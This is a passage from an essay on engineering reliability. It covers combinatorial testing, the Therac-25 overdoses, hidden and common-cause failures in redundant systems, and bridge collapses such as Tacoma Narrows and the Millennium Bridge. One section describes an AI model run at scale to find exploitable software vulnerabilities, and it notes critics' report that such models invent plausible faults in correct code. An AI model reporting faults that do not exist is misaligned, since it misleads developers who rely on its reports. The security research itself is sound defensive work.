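A trigger can be rare because it requires several conditions at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions each failure needed. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is set to "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two.

Most of the failures studied needed only one or two conditions. An earlier study by Wallace and Kuhn examined 15 years of US medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 had enough detail to analyse. Tests of every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more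 than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a NASA data system and found a similar pattern.

The medical devices, which were finished products, had a higher share of failures that needed only two conditions than any of the larger development projects. The researchers had expected faults in finished products to need more conditions than faults in software still under development, since testers should already have removed the easy ones.

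These results are the basis of combinatorial testing. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ possible combinations. If no failure needs more than four conditions, testers only have to cover every combination of values for every group of four inputs. There are 48,450,000 of those, but each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 4,845 of them. Without overlap between tests, 10,000 would cover them all. Some overlap is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that 20,000 would be enough. To cover every combination of values for every pair of inputs, one tool generated only 180 tests.

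Kuhn works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which promotes the method. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that tests of all four-way to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing did. NIST adds that nobody can guarantee this for all defects.

Testers also have to pick the right values. Most real inputs have too many possible values to try them all, so testers sort the values into classes and try one or two from each. FFmpeg's fault needed only one unusual condition, a frame with 65,536 slices, but testers who chose 500 slices to stand for "many" would have missed it, whatever other values they combined it with. CrowdStrike's fault also needed only one condition, but this method would have caught it, because "wildcard" and "specific criterion" are the obvious classes for each field.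 Kuhn and colleagues warn that combinatorial testing may be less effective when the order of events matters, as it did in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

The low counts may also partly reflect how the data were gathered. More than two thirds of the medical recalls had too little detail to analyse, and a failure that needs seven conditions is presumably harder to reproduce and describe than one that needs two. Faults that have never caused a failure do not appear in the data. The studies are good evidence about failures that somebody has explained, but weaker evidence that no fault needs more than six conditions.

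### Finding a fault without waiting for its trigger

A person reading the code can find a fault without triggering it. CrowdStrike's mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values was in the source files, and on the day of the outage the company wrote an automatic check that compares the two numbers whenever it builds the sensor. Careful readers could also have noticed that FFmpeg's slice numbers could grow too large for its table, but by Anthropic's account none of them did in the 16 years after the rewrite.

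A formal proof can show that a program has some property for every possible input, such as never reading past the end of a list. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini identified two problems with proofs: people and proof software make mistakes, and a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. CrowdStrike's validation program, which did not produce proofs, had the second problem because it checked new patterns against an incorrect description. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that proof tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

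In Anthropic's search, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked Mythos Preview to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, picks out places where something might go wrong, and runs the program to check. For the FFmpeg fault, the model can deliberately build a frame with 65,536 slices. The researchers ran many copies of the model on different files and used a final copy to judge whether each report was real and important.

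About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They yielded the 1998 fault and several dozen other findings, at a few hundred dollars each. The run that found the 1998 fault cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues considered the 16-year-old fault less serious because an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the program.

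These figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders could check few of them in April 2026 because the company was withholding details of faults that were still open to attack. Anthropic hired security experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. This measures how well the model rates the severity of faults, but not how often it reports a fault that doesn't exist.

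Bruce Schneier and David Lie made this objection in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* later that month. They called the published examples a "highlight reel" and wrote that similar models have invented plausible faults in correct code. They expected Mythos Preview to do worse on software unlike its training data, such as the programs in industrial control systems and medical devices. They reported that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published finds with smaller, public models. If so, the method does not depend on one company's model, although a fault is easier to find once somebody has announced it.

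The objection about false alarms is weaker for faults like the one in FFmpeg. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, partly because an existing tool, Address Sanitizer, detects them reliably when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues had not yet found a false positive in their FFmpeg work. No such tool exists for a program that calculates a slightly wrong drug dose, because someone has to know the right dose to recognize the error.

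Even a very good search does not establish the failure rate that Butler and Finelli were looking for. If 1,000 runs turn up several dozen faults, repairing them makes the program safer, but nobody knows how many are left or how often they will cause failures. Repairs also take time. When Anthropic published its results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic was having people check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming the developers.

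## How can backup systems hide faults?

Ordinary use can trigger a fault several times a week without anyone finding it, because a backup masks the error. The system still works, so its users have no reason to look for the fault. The fault becomes dangerous once someone removes the backup or the backup breaks unnoticed.

### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

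The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired its electron beam at a target and passed the resulting X-rays through a filter. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment. A turntable moved the target and filter into place for X-ray treatment, and moved magnets that spread the beam into place for electron treatment. If the machine used the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

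An earlier machine, the Therac-20, offered the same two treatments. AECL and a French partner, CGR, had based it on an older model that worked without a computer, and they kept that model's hardware protection. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented the machine from running in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the earlier software but left many of the safety checks to the computer.

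On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. Meanwhile, the program was setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about as long. It should have kept checking for changes until it finished, but a coding mistake ended the checks after the first magnet. One part of the program therefore kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another part read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently had no check that the two agreed.

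The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed a dose of 6 units of radiation instead of 202. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed a key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when the prescribed dose was 180. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

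The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. It occurred when the operator corrected the entry quickly. Slower corrections led to the right treatment, and the centre had treated more than 500 patients in two years before the first accident.

Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the bug behind the Tyler accidents. It took him two months to find out. He noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Leveson and Turner report that Borger traced the blown fuses to the bug by experimenting. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

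The students had triggered the fault and caused an error, but the hardware had stopped that error from reaching the patient. The blown fuses were visible, but they looked like an electrical nuisance, and the centre had put up with them since acquiring the machine.

The Therac-20's record was evidence only that its software was safe with those interlocks in place. Leveson and Turner warn against the common assumption that past use makes reused software safe in a new machine. AECL also left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The analysis gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, apparently counting only hardware faults. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but he meant hours of use. By the 3/n rule, even 2,700 hours without a failure would show only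 that the software failed less often than about once every 900 hours.

People were also slower to suspect the machine because they trusted its safeguards. An operator involved in one overdose testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock, AECL called it redundant.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL proposed a new circuit that would shut off the beam independently of the software. It had not yet installed the changes when a different software fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. According to an AECL manager, the planned changes would have prevented that accident too. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes the company's later review, in which a consultant inspected the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection. He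 found no path through the code that would cause a failure, but the code was too complex for him to rule one out, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

### When the backup has already failed

A standby part can fail while nobody is using it. *Hidden Safety Systems Failures and their Contribution to Catastrophic Events* (English, Yunusa-Kaltungo and Palcic, 2025) defines hidden failures as those not apparent in normal operation, and notes that they often affect standby and protective functions. The Boeing 737's rudder control had two slides and relied mostly on one of them. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed out that the other could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods.

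A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a standby pump fails at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years, and that its owner tests it once a year and repairs it if necessary. The chance that it has failed t hours after a test is about λt. This chance climbs steadily from zero to λT, where T is the time between tests, so on average it is half of λT:

average unavailability ≈ λT/2 = 10⁻⁵ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4%

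Unavailability here means the chance that the pump will not work in an emergency. A pump that breaks only once in 11 years would still be broken in about one emergency in 23.

Engineers call this kind of check a proof test. Monthly tests would cut the figure to about 0.4%, because each failure would stay hidden for a shorter time. An alarm on the pump can do nearly as well. If it reports 90% of failures immediately and repairs take a day, those failures add 0.02%. The 10% that the alarm misses stay hidden until the yearly test and add another 0.44%.

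But a proof test finds only the failures that show up under test conditions. Starting the pump for a minute may not reveal that it overheats under full load. If the yearly test misses a tenth of all failures, and nobody replaces the pump for 20 years, those failures alone make the pump unavailable about 8% of the time, on average. Testing monthly instead would not reduce that 8%. The alarm needs testing too, since it can fail silently, as Titan's microphones did.

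A separate alarm should report when the backup takes over, so that someone repairs the main part.

### When both backups fail together

The obvious remedy for an unreliable standby pump is a second one. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed t hours after a test is (λt)². Averaged over the year, this gives:

(λT)²/3 = 0.0876² / 3 ≈ 0.26%

The chance that both pumps are broken at once is higher than 0.19%, the square of each pump's 4.4% chance, because the owner tests both on the same day and both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Testing them six months apart would reduce the chance to about 0.16%.

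Real pumps often share a power supply, a manufacturer or a mechanic. When several supposedly independent parts fail together for one reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A simple model assumes that a fixed share β of each part's failures affects all the parts at once. If β is 10%, the shared failures alone contribute:

βλT/2 = 0.1 × 4.4% ≈ 0.44%

The table shows the chance that no pump works when all pumps are tested yearly on the same day. Independent failures of the two pumps contribute another 0.21%, since only 90% of failures are now independent.

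| Number of pumps | No shared causes | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 0.65% |
| 3 | 0.017% | 0.45% |

If the pumps' failures have no shared causes, the third pump makes the system about 15 times more reliable. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, it removes less than a third of the risk, and no number of extra pumps could bring the risk below 0.44%. The owner would then gain more by testing more often or giving the pumps separate power supplies.

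*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives examples from aviation. In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines after flying through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted once the plane had descended out of the cloud. On a Lockheed L-1011, multiple engines failed because mechanics had left the rubber seals (O-rings) out of all three engines' oil systems. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft on long ocean routes must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

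Two power supplies at a gas terminal in Milpitas, California, began to produce erratic voltages in September 2010 while workers were replacing other electrical equipment. English and colleagues explain that this made pressure sensors give falsely low readings, so valves opened fully and pressure rose in the pipeline. A section with a bad weld from 1956 burst in San Bruno, and the fire killed eight people. The main cause was the weld, which had weakened over the years, but the power supplies contributed. Having two of them did not help, because both malfunctioned at the same time.

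### Do separately written programs fail independently?

Two copies of the same program have the same faults, so a second copy gives no protection against them. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to solve this with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. If the teams made unrelated mistakes, the majority would rarely be wrong.

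Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for an imaginary missile defence system. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected if failures had been independent. On a few of those 1,255 inputs, as many as eight programs failed.

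Programmers who don't copy from each other can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program has a separate 10% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent overall, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Because the same inputs are hard for both, they fail together on one in 10,000.

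The experiment was limited because its programmers were students and its programs were small. A joint failure rate ten times higher than independence would predict can still be much lower than the failure rate of a single program. The result shows that we cannot estimate the joint failure rate by multiplying the individual rates, but it does not show that a second program is useless. Downer draws much the same conclusion from experiments on diverse designs, which improve safety over identical copies, but by less than full independence would. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, points to a new paper that uses Knight and Leveson's specification to study the same question with AI coding agents.

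*The Therac-25*, Leveson's look back 30 years after the accidents, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. If the same computer runs both the machine and its interlock, one software fault may disable both.

### The fallacy of defence in depth

In a plant with many layers of protection, a technician who leaves a valve shut may notice nothing, because the other layers still work. The mistake stays in place and nobody learns from it. Over months, other people can make other mistakes, until an ordinary event happens while several layers are out of action. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people operate nuclear and chemical plants, called this the fallacy of defence in depth. He contrasted it with driving in Paris at rush hour, where a driver who makes a mistake usually finds out within seconds. The fallacy is one source of Reason's Swiss cheese model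 of accidents.

He also argued that commercial pressure tends to weaken the layers. A manager who cuts one check saves money and sees no harm, because the remaining layers hide the effect. The manager of the next layer can reason the same way. Each decision may look safe to a manager who assumes that all the other layers are intact.

Human backups have a similar problem. Downer cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's warning that when two people share a task, each may rely on the other to do it. Squaring one inspector's error rate would not account for this, because the second inspector's presence changes how carefully the first one works.

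### What redundancy can prove

Engineers use redundancy, meaning spare parts or systems that can take over, to make a system safer. Downer argues that they also use it so that they can prove the system's safety on paper. If tests show that a part fails once in 10,000 flights, two such parts should fail together once in 100 million. Engineers can calculate this number without running 100 million flights, so redundancy appears to solve the problem that Butler and Finelli found with testing.

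But the calculation needs a figure for how independent the parts' failures are. To measure how often two parts fail together, engineers would have to test them together, and for very rare failures that takes as long as the test they were trying to avoid. Making the parts different helps, but nobody has a good measure of how different they are. Two engines of different designs could both fail in volcanic ash if neither design team had considered it.

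Parts can also damage each other. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. Downer gives an invented example in which more engines make an aircraft less safe. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and one working engine is enough to keep it flying. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8%. With four, total loss of power becomes very unlikely, but twice as many engines can explode, so the chance of losing the aircraft rises to 3.9%. Boeing made a similar argument, with far lower probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

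Backups usually need a mechanism that detects a failure and switches over, and that mechanism can also fail. Giving it a backup would require another such mechanism. Sometimes a pilot does the switching. At Kegworth, England, in 1989, the crew of a Boeing 737 with one bad engine shut down the good one. Downer notes that the official calculation for an aircraft usually leaves out such human errors.

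A very low calculated probability can lead people to disbelieve a real failure. Before the volcanic ash incident, airlines considered the loss of four engines so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

### How regulators limit hidden failures

The average risk across all flights can meet a safety limit even when some flights exceed it. Suppose a catastrophe needs two failures, one hidden and one obvious. The hidden failure is present on one flight in ten, and the obvious one happens once in 10⁸ hours. The average risk is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the usual limit for airliners. But the flights with the hidden failure take off with no backup, and their risk is ten times the limit.

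The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* rule, which took effect in September 2024, covers new designs of large airliners. It requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, or else to minimise how long they can stay hidden. The rule is stricter if two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could remain hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer then has to show three things:

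- Adding further fault tolerance would be impractical.
- The hidden failures that could combine with any one obvious failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.
- If a hidden failure is already present, the chance of a catastrophe is still "remote", which FAA guidance puts at about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.

The example above fails the second requirement by a factor of 100. If a standby part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability that it has failed reaches 1 in 1,000 after 100 hours, so an airline would have to check it at least every 100 hours. An alarm that reliably reports the failure before the next flight would avoid the problem, because the failure would not stay hidden for more than one flight.

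The rule makes it harder to justify a neglected backup by pointing to a very reliable main system. Its calculations still depend on engineers knowing which failures can stay hidden and which share a cause.

### Is redundancy the right main remedy?

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They argue that redundancy works against random failures, but many accidents in complex systems have other causes. Software can follow a mistaken specification without any part failing, and a second computer with the same specification will issue the same dangerous command. Extra parts also make a system more complicated. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety came loose and blocked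 the coolant, and part of the core melted.

They would rather remove the hazard. A factory can replace a dangerous chemical with a harmless one, or designers can simplify a system and keep its parts from affecting each other. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake.

Aviation offers the strongest argument for redundancy. Nobody can build an engine that never fails, or prove by testing that a single computer will fail less than once in a billion hours. Airliners are still about as safe in service as regulators predict, and they depend on backups for nearly every critical function, including the airframe's structure.

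The record does not show how much of that safety comes from redundancy. Downer thinks confidence in new airliners rests mostly on long experience with similar older ones, and less on redundancy calculations than it seems to. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, attributes falling accident rates, particularly in aviation, to an approach that treats safety as a property of the whole system. Airliners have benefited from redundancy, long experience and the whole-system approach at the same time, so their overall accident rate cannot show how much each contributed.

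The two Therac machines make a more direct comparison, because they had the same software fault but different hardware protection. The fault blew fuses on the Therac-20 and killed patients on the Therac-25. This is good evidence for a backup that works on a different principle from the part it protects, and Dulac and colleagues would probably accept it, since they list interlocks among their alternatives to redundancy. Their objection to redundancy applies much more strongly to a second copy of the same software, which would have failed in the same way in Tyler.

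## Why do designs fail outside the range in which they were tested?

The Therac-20's software had proved safe behind hardware interlocks, but AECL then reused it in a machine with fewer of them. Bridge builders take a similar risk when they make a span longer or a deck lighter than any before. They leave the tested range, which is the set of loads, sizes, speeds, inputs or settings in which experience has shown a design works. An effect too small to notice in earlier bridges may then bring down the new one.

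Weight is the simplest effect of this kind. If a mason doubles every dimension of a stone beam, the beam weighs eight times as much but its cross-section is only four times as large, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A granite beam one metre long and ten centimetres deep uses about 2% of its strength to hold itself up. A beam of the same shape 50 metres long would use all of it. Breaking beams of one and two metres would not reveal the problem, because the share rises only from 2% to 4%, and pieces of stone vary in strength by more than that.

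Failing outside the tested range is different from failing because of a rare trigger. FFmpeg's fault needed a frame with 65,536 slices, which ordinary videos never have, but the 50-metre beam breaks as soon as the mason removes the props. More successful tests of short beams would not reveal the long beam's weakness.

Designs other than bridges have also failed outside the range in which they were tested. The Ariane 5 rocket gained sideways speed faster than its reused software could handle, the space shuttle Challenger took off in colder weather than on any earlier shuttle flight, and Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had carried. People also ask AI models questions unlike those in the developers' tests.

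### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed four months later. Its 853-metre main span was the third longest of any suspension bridge at the time. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, its width was only 1/72 of that length, making it narrower relative to its span than any earlier bridge.

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables, and girders or trusses along its sides keep it from bending too much under traffic. Engineers of the time commonly used deflection theory, which accounts for how heavily loaded cables resist changes of shape. The theory implied that the girders added little to the stiffness of a long bridge. According to STRUCTURE magazine, designers therefore sized them to resist wind from the side, which they treated as a steady force. This let them make the girders shallow, and at Tacoma the ratio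 of span to girder depth was more than twice that of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Wind had already wrecked suspension bridges in the 19th century. A storm destroyed the Wheeling bridge over the Ohio River in 1854, according to a letter in American Scientist's *Errors Bridge Centuries* (2009). Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering at Duke University, described in American Scientist (2004) how the bridge designer John Roebling studied such failures and added diagonal cables to limit the motion. Designers in the 20th century considered these cables redundant and left them out. Through the 1930s they also made decks narrower, since bridges in remote places needed only two lanes. By the end of the decade, several of the new bridges were moving in unexpected ways.

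Workmen noticed the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rising and falling in waves before they had finished building it. On the morning of 7 November 1940, the wind reached 42 miles per hour (68 km/h). STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reports that the deck was moving up and down 38 times a minute when it suddenly slowed to 12 cycles a minute and began to twist, tilting as much as 45 degrees each way. Live Science's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapses, forcing a complete rethink in structural engineering* reports that a cable had slipped at midspan, leaving it in two unequal lengths and allowing the twisting to start. The deck eventually broke up.

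Engineers call this kind of motion torsional flutter. As the deck twisted, it met the wind at a different angle, and the pressure of the air changed. On a deck of this shape, the changed pressure pushed in the direction in which the deck was already turning, so every twist took more energy from the wind. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce the motion to one equation for the angle of twist, θ:

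θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here θ′ is the speed of twisting, θ″ is its rate of change, and ω sets how fast the deck naturally oscillates. The constant b is the damping, the friction that brings a swinging object to rest, and a is the push of the wind, which depends on wind speed. The peaks of the motion change in proportion to e^((a−b)t/2), where t is time, so every twist dies away if a is smaller than b, but even a tiny twist grows until something breaks if a is larger.

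### Why resonance is the wrong explanation

Physics textbooks long used the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as an example of resonance, in which small pushes add up if they match an object's own rhythm, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. On this explanation, the wind would have pushed in regular gusts or eddies that happened to match the rhythm of the deck.

Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* reports that later physicists rejected this account. If resonance had been the cause, the twisting would have been strongest at one wind speed and weaker at lower and higher speeds. Bernard Feldman reviewed the evidence in 2003 and found no such peak. In flutter, the rhythm comes from the deck, and even a steady wind can keep the motion going. Live Science quotes the state's transport department as saying that the forces "were no longer caused by wind", which is an overstatement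 because the wind still supplied the energy.

With flutter, a bridge can be in more danger as the wind rises above the critical speed. An engineer who expected resonance would look for one dangerous wind speed and might think the bridge safe above it.

The designers had planned for a steady sideways push, which does not depend on how the deck moves, so no calculation based on it could have predicted flutter, however strong a wind they assumed. *Failed Bridges* (2010), The Happy Pontist's review of a book by the engineer Joachim Scheer, quotes Scheer's view that there is "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". In his experience, the designers had usually never considered the possibility, or had been grossly rash.

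### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. In *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, published in Ingenia, two of the bridge's engineers at the firm Arup report that up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When it was crowded, the deck swayed so far from side to side that people held on to the balustrades, but it moved up and down only as much as the designers had predicted. The bridge closed two days later.

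People push sideways as well as down when they walk, but the sideways force is about a tenth as large. Engineers assumed that these small forces would mostly cancel in a crowd, since some people push left while others push right. The assumption is reasonable if the deck stays still.

Arup tested people on moving platforms and then put crowds on the bridge itself. The engineers found that when the deck moves, each walker pushes it on average in the direction of its motion, with a force proportional to its speed. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, concluded that this could happen on any bridge with enough people on it if its sideways frequency was below about 1.3 swings a second. They derived a formula for the critical number of walkers, which Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give in this general form:

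N = 4πcfM / μk

- c is the bridge's damping, as a fraction of the damping that would just stop it from swinging at all.
- f is the number of sideways swings per second.
- M is the mass that takes part in the swaying, in kilograms.
- μ allows for where people are. It is 0.5 if they are spread evenly along a span that sways most in the middle.
- k is the average sideways force per walker for each metre per second of deck speed. Low and Burnton use 300 newtons.

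The formula compares two flows of energy. If the deck moves sideways at speed V, damping removes energy at a rate of 4πcfM × V², and N walkers supply it at a rate of μkN × V². The critical number of walkers is the N at which these rates are equal. V² cancels out, so the critical number is the same for a small sway and a large one.

For an example, the bridge can have the values that Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, used in simulations: a mass of 113,000 kg, 1.035 swings a second and damping of about 2%. The top of the formula is then about 29,250, and each walker takes away 0.5 × 300 = 150:

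N = 29,250 / 150 = 195

On the real bridge, the sway began to grow rapidly at about 165 people. The agreement is rough, but k is a rounded design value and walkers vary. The table shows what the formula implies for a small sway, such as one a gust of wind might cause.

| Walkers | Damping left | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,250 | Halves in 5 seconds |
| 100 | 14,250 | Halves in 11 seconds |
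| 150 | 6,750 | Halves in 23 seconds |
| 190 | 750 | Halves in 3.5 minutes |
| 200 | −750 | Doubles in 3.5 minutes |
| 250 | −8,250 | Doubles in 19 seconds |

The bridge would seem steady with 190 people on it but would soon be impossible to walk on with 250. ENR's *New explanation given for London's wobbling Millennium Bridge after two decades* likewise reports that in Arup's trials the movement jumped at a critical load instead of rising gradually with the number of walkers.

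### Did the crowd fall into step?

Arup's engineers thought that the deck first moved slightly because some people happened to walk in step. In their account, people then found it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck, which made it sway further, so more people fell into step. This became the popular explanation.

Belykh and colleagues argue that the order is wrong. Suppose two people put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing the deck left and the other pushing it equally hard to the right. If the deck now moves left, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. The two forces no longer cancel, and the remaining force points in the direction the deck is moving, even if neither person changes the timing of their steps.

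They tested the idea with three computer models of walkers. In one, the bridge became unstable even though the walkers could not adjust their timing. In another, the walkers readily fell into step, but only after the bridge had begun to sway strongly. Observations of real bridges also support the idea. Belykh and colleagues list almost 30 bridges that have swayed under crowds, with little evidence of people walking in step. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways motions at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm. Arup's *The Millennium Bridge* now also describes people adding to the motion as they try to steady themselves.

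The models are simplified, and a walker's effect on the sway varies greatly. At some combinations of walking and bridge rhythm, walkers steady the bridge. But a model that becomes unstable without synchronisation is strong evidence that synchronisation isn't necessary for a bridge to become unstable.

The correction by Belykh and colleagues keeps the form of Arup's formula, which divides the bridge's own damping by the average amount that each walker takes away. The two explanations differ on which bridges are safe. A designer who blamed synchronisation might leave the dampers off a bridge that sways 0.4 times a second, because hardly anyone would walk slowly enough to keep time with it. Belykh and colleagues call that dangerous. Arup's measurements had already pointed to the same danger, since its engineers found no lower limit to the frequencies at risk.

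### What was new about the bridge?

Petroski attributes the Millennium Bridge's swaying to pushing a familiar type of bridge too far. Arup's engineers deny that its innovations caused the swaying, and point to the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large, conventional road bridge that swayed under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. The formula supports their general point, because it doesn't include span or appearance. A bridge leaves its tested range when the crowd becomes too large for its mass, frequency and damping. But Belykh and colleagues note that the Millennium Bridge was unusually flexible sideways and fairly light, which made it easier for a crowd to push it out of that range.

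Other engineers had seen the effect before. A German footbridge swayed under 300 to 400 people in 1972, but Arup's engineers write that such cases were not widely published and that existing descriptions gave no figures for the force. Before the Solférino footbridge in Paris opened in 1999, its builders tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat. The bridge swayed on its first day and closed. Dancing to a beat is a good test for resonance, but it did not reproduce a large crowd walking normally.

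### Do bridges fail every 30 years?

Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker (1977), in *Structural accidents and their causes*, argued that engineers repeatedly extend a successful type of bridge until an effect they have neglected destroys one. According to Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, they examined a number of prominent bridge failures. They noticed that some of the best-known ones were about 30 years apart:

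| Bridge | Year | Type | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | – |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Iron truss | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Steel cantilever | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, US | 1940 | Suspension | 33 |
| Milford Haven, Wales | 1970 | Steel box girder | 30 |

Sibly and Walker suggested that the 30-year gap between accidents might be the time it takes one generation of engineers to replace another. The newer engineers would know the method but no longer know why it works or when its assumptions hold. They blamed the accidents on the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", but admitted that the gap might be a coincidence.

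Four intervals are very little evidence, especially when someone has picked the five failures from the many in the history of bridges. Suppose dramatic bridge failures happen at random, about once every five years. A researcher who starts from one failure and searches the calendar years from 27 to 33 years later will find another about 75% of the time. The chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 32%, and higher if the researcher can choose where to start.

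Some of the bridges also fit the explanation poorly. Petroski writes that none of the Tay Bridge's individual spans exceeded what engineers had built before. Its designer had assumed barely a fifth of the possible wind force, and a court of inquiry blamed weak bracing. The Milford Haven bridge did not follow decades of success. Firth's *Learning from history* describes steel box girders as a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s. Several failed within a few years, including the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne in 1970, which killed 35 people. Another failed in East Germany in 1973, and Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* says the authorities kept it secret.

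Forecasting failures is a fairer test of a pattern than finding the pattern afterwards. In the early 1990s Petroski predicted a major failure around 2000, most probably of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to towers. No completed cable-stayed bridge failed. In 2004 he proposed that the Solférino and Millennium footbridges fulfilled the prediction, although they were a different type and neither collapsed. When a 40-year-old highway bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, Discover magazine suggested that the expected collapse had come seven years late. If all these events count as fulfilling the forecast, it could hardly have been wrong.

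The evidence for the interval is therefore weak, but the explanation does not depend on it, because designers can forget the limits of a method after five years or fifty. The inspector who approved the Dee bridge in 1846 disliked that kind of construction, and all but admitted that he had passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

### How to extend a design more safely

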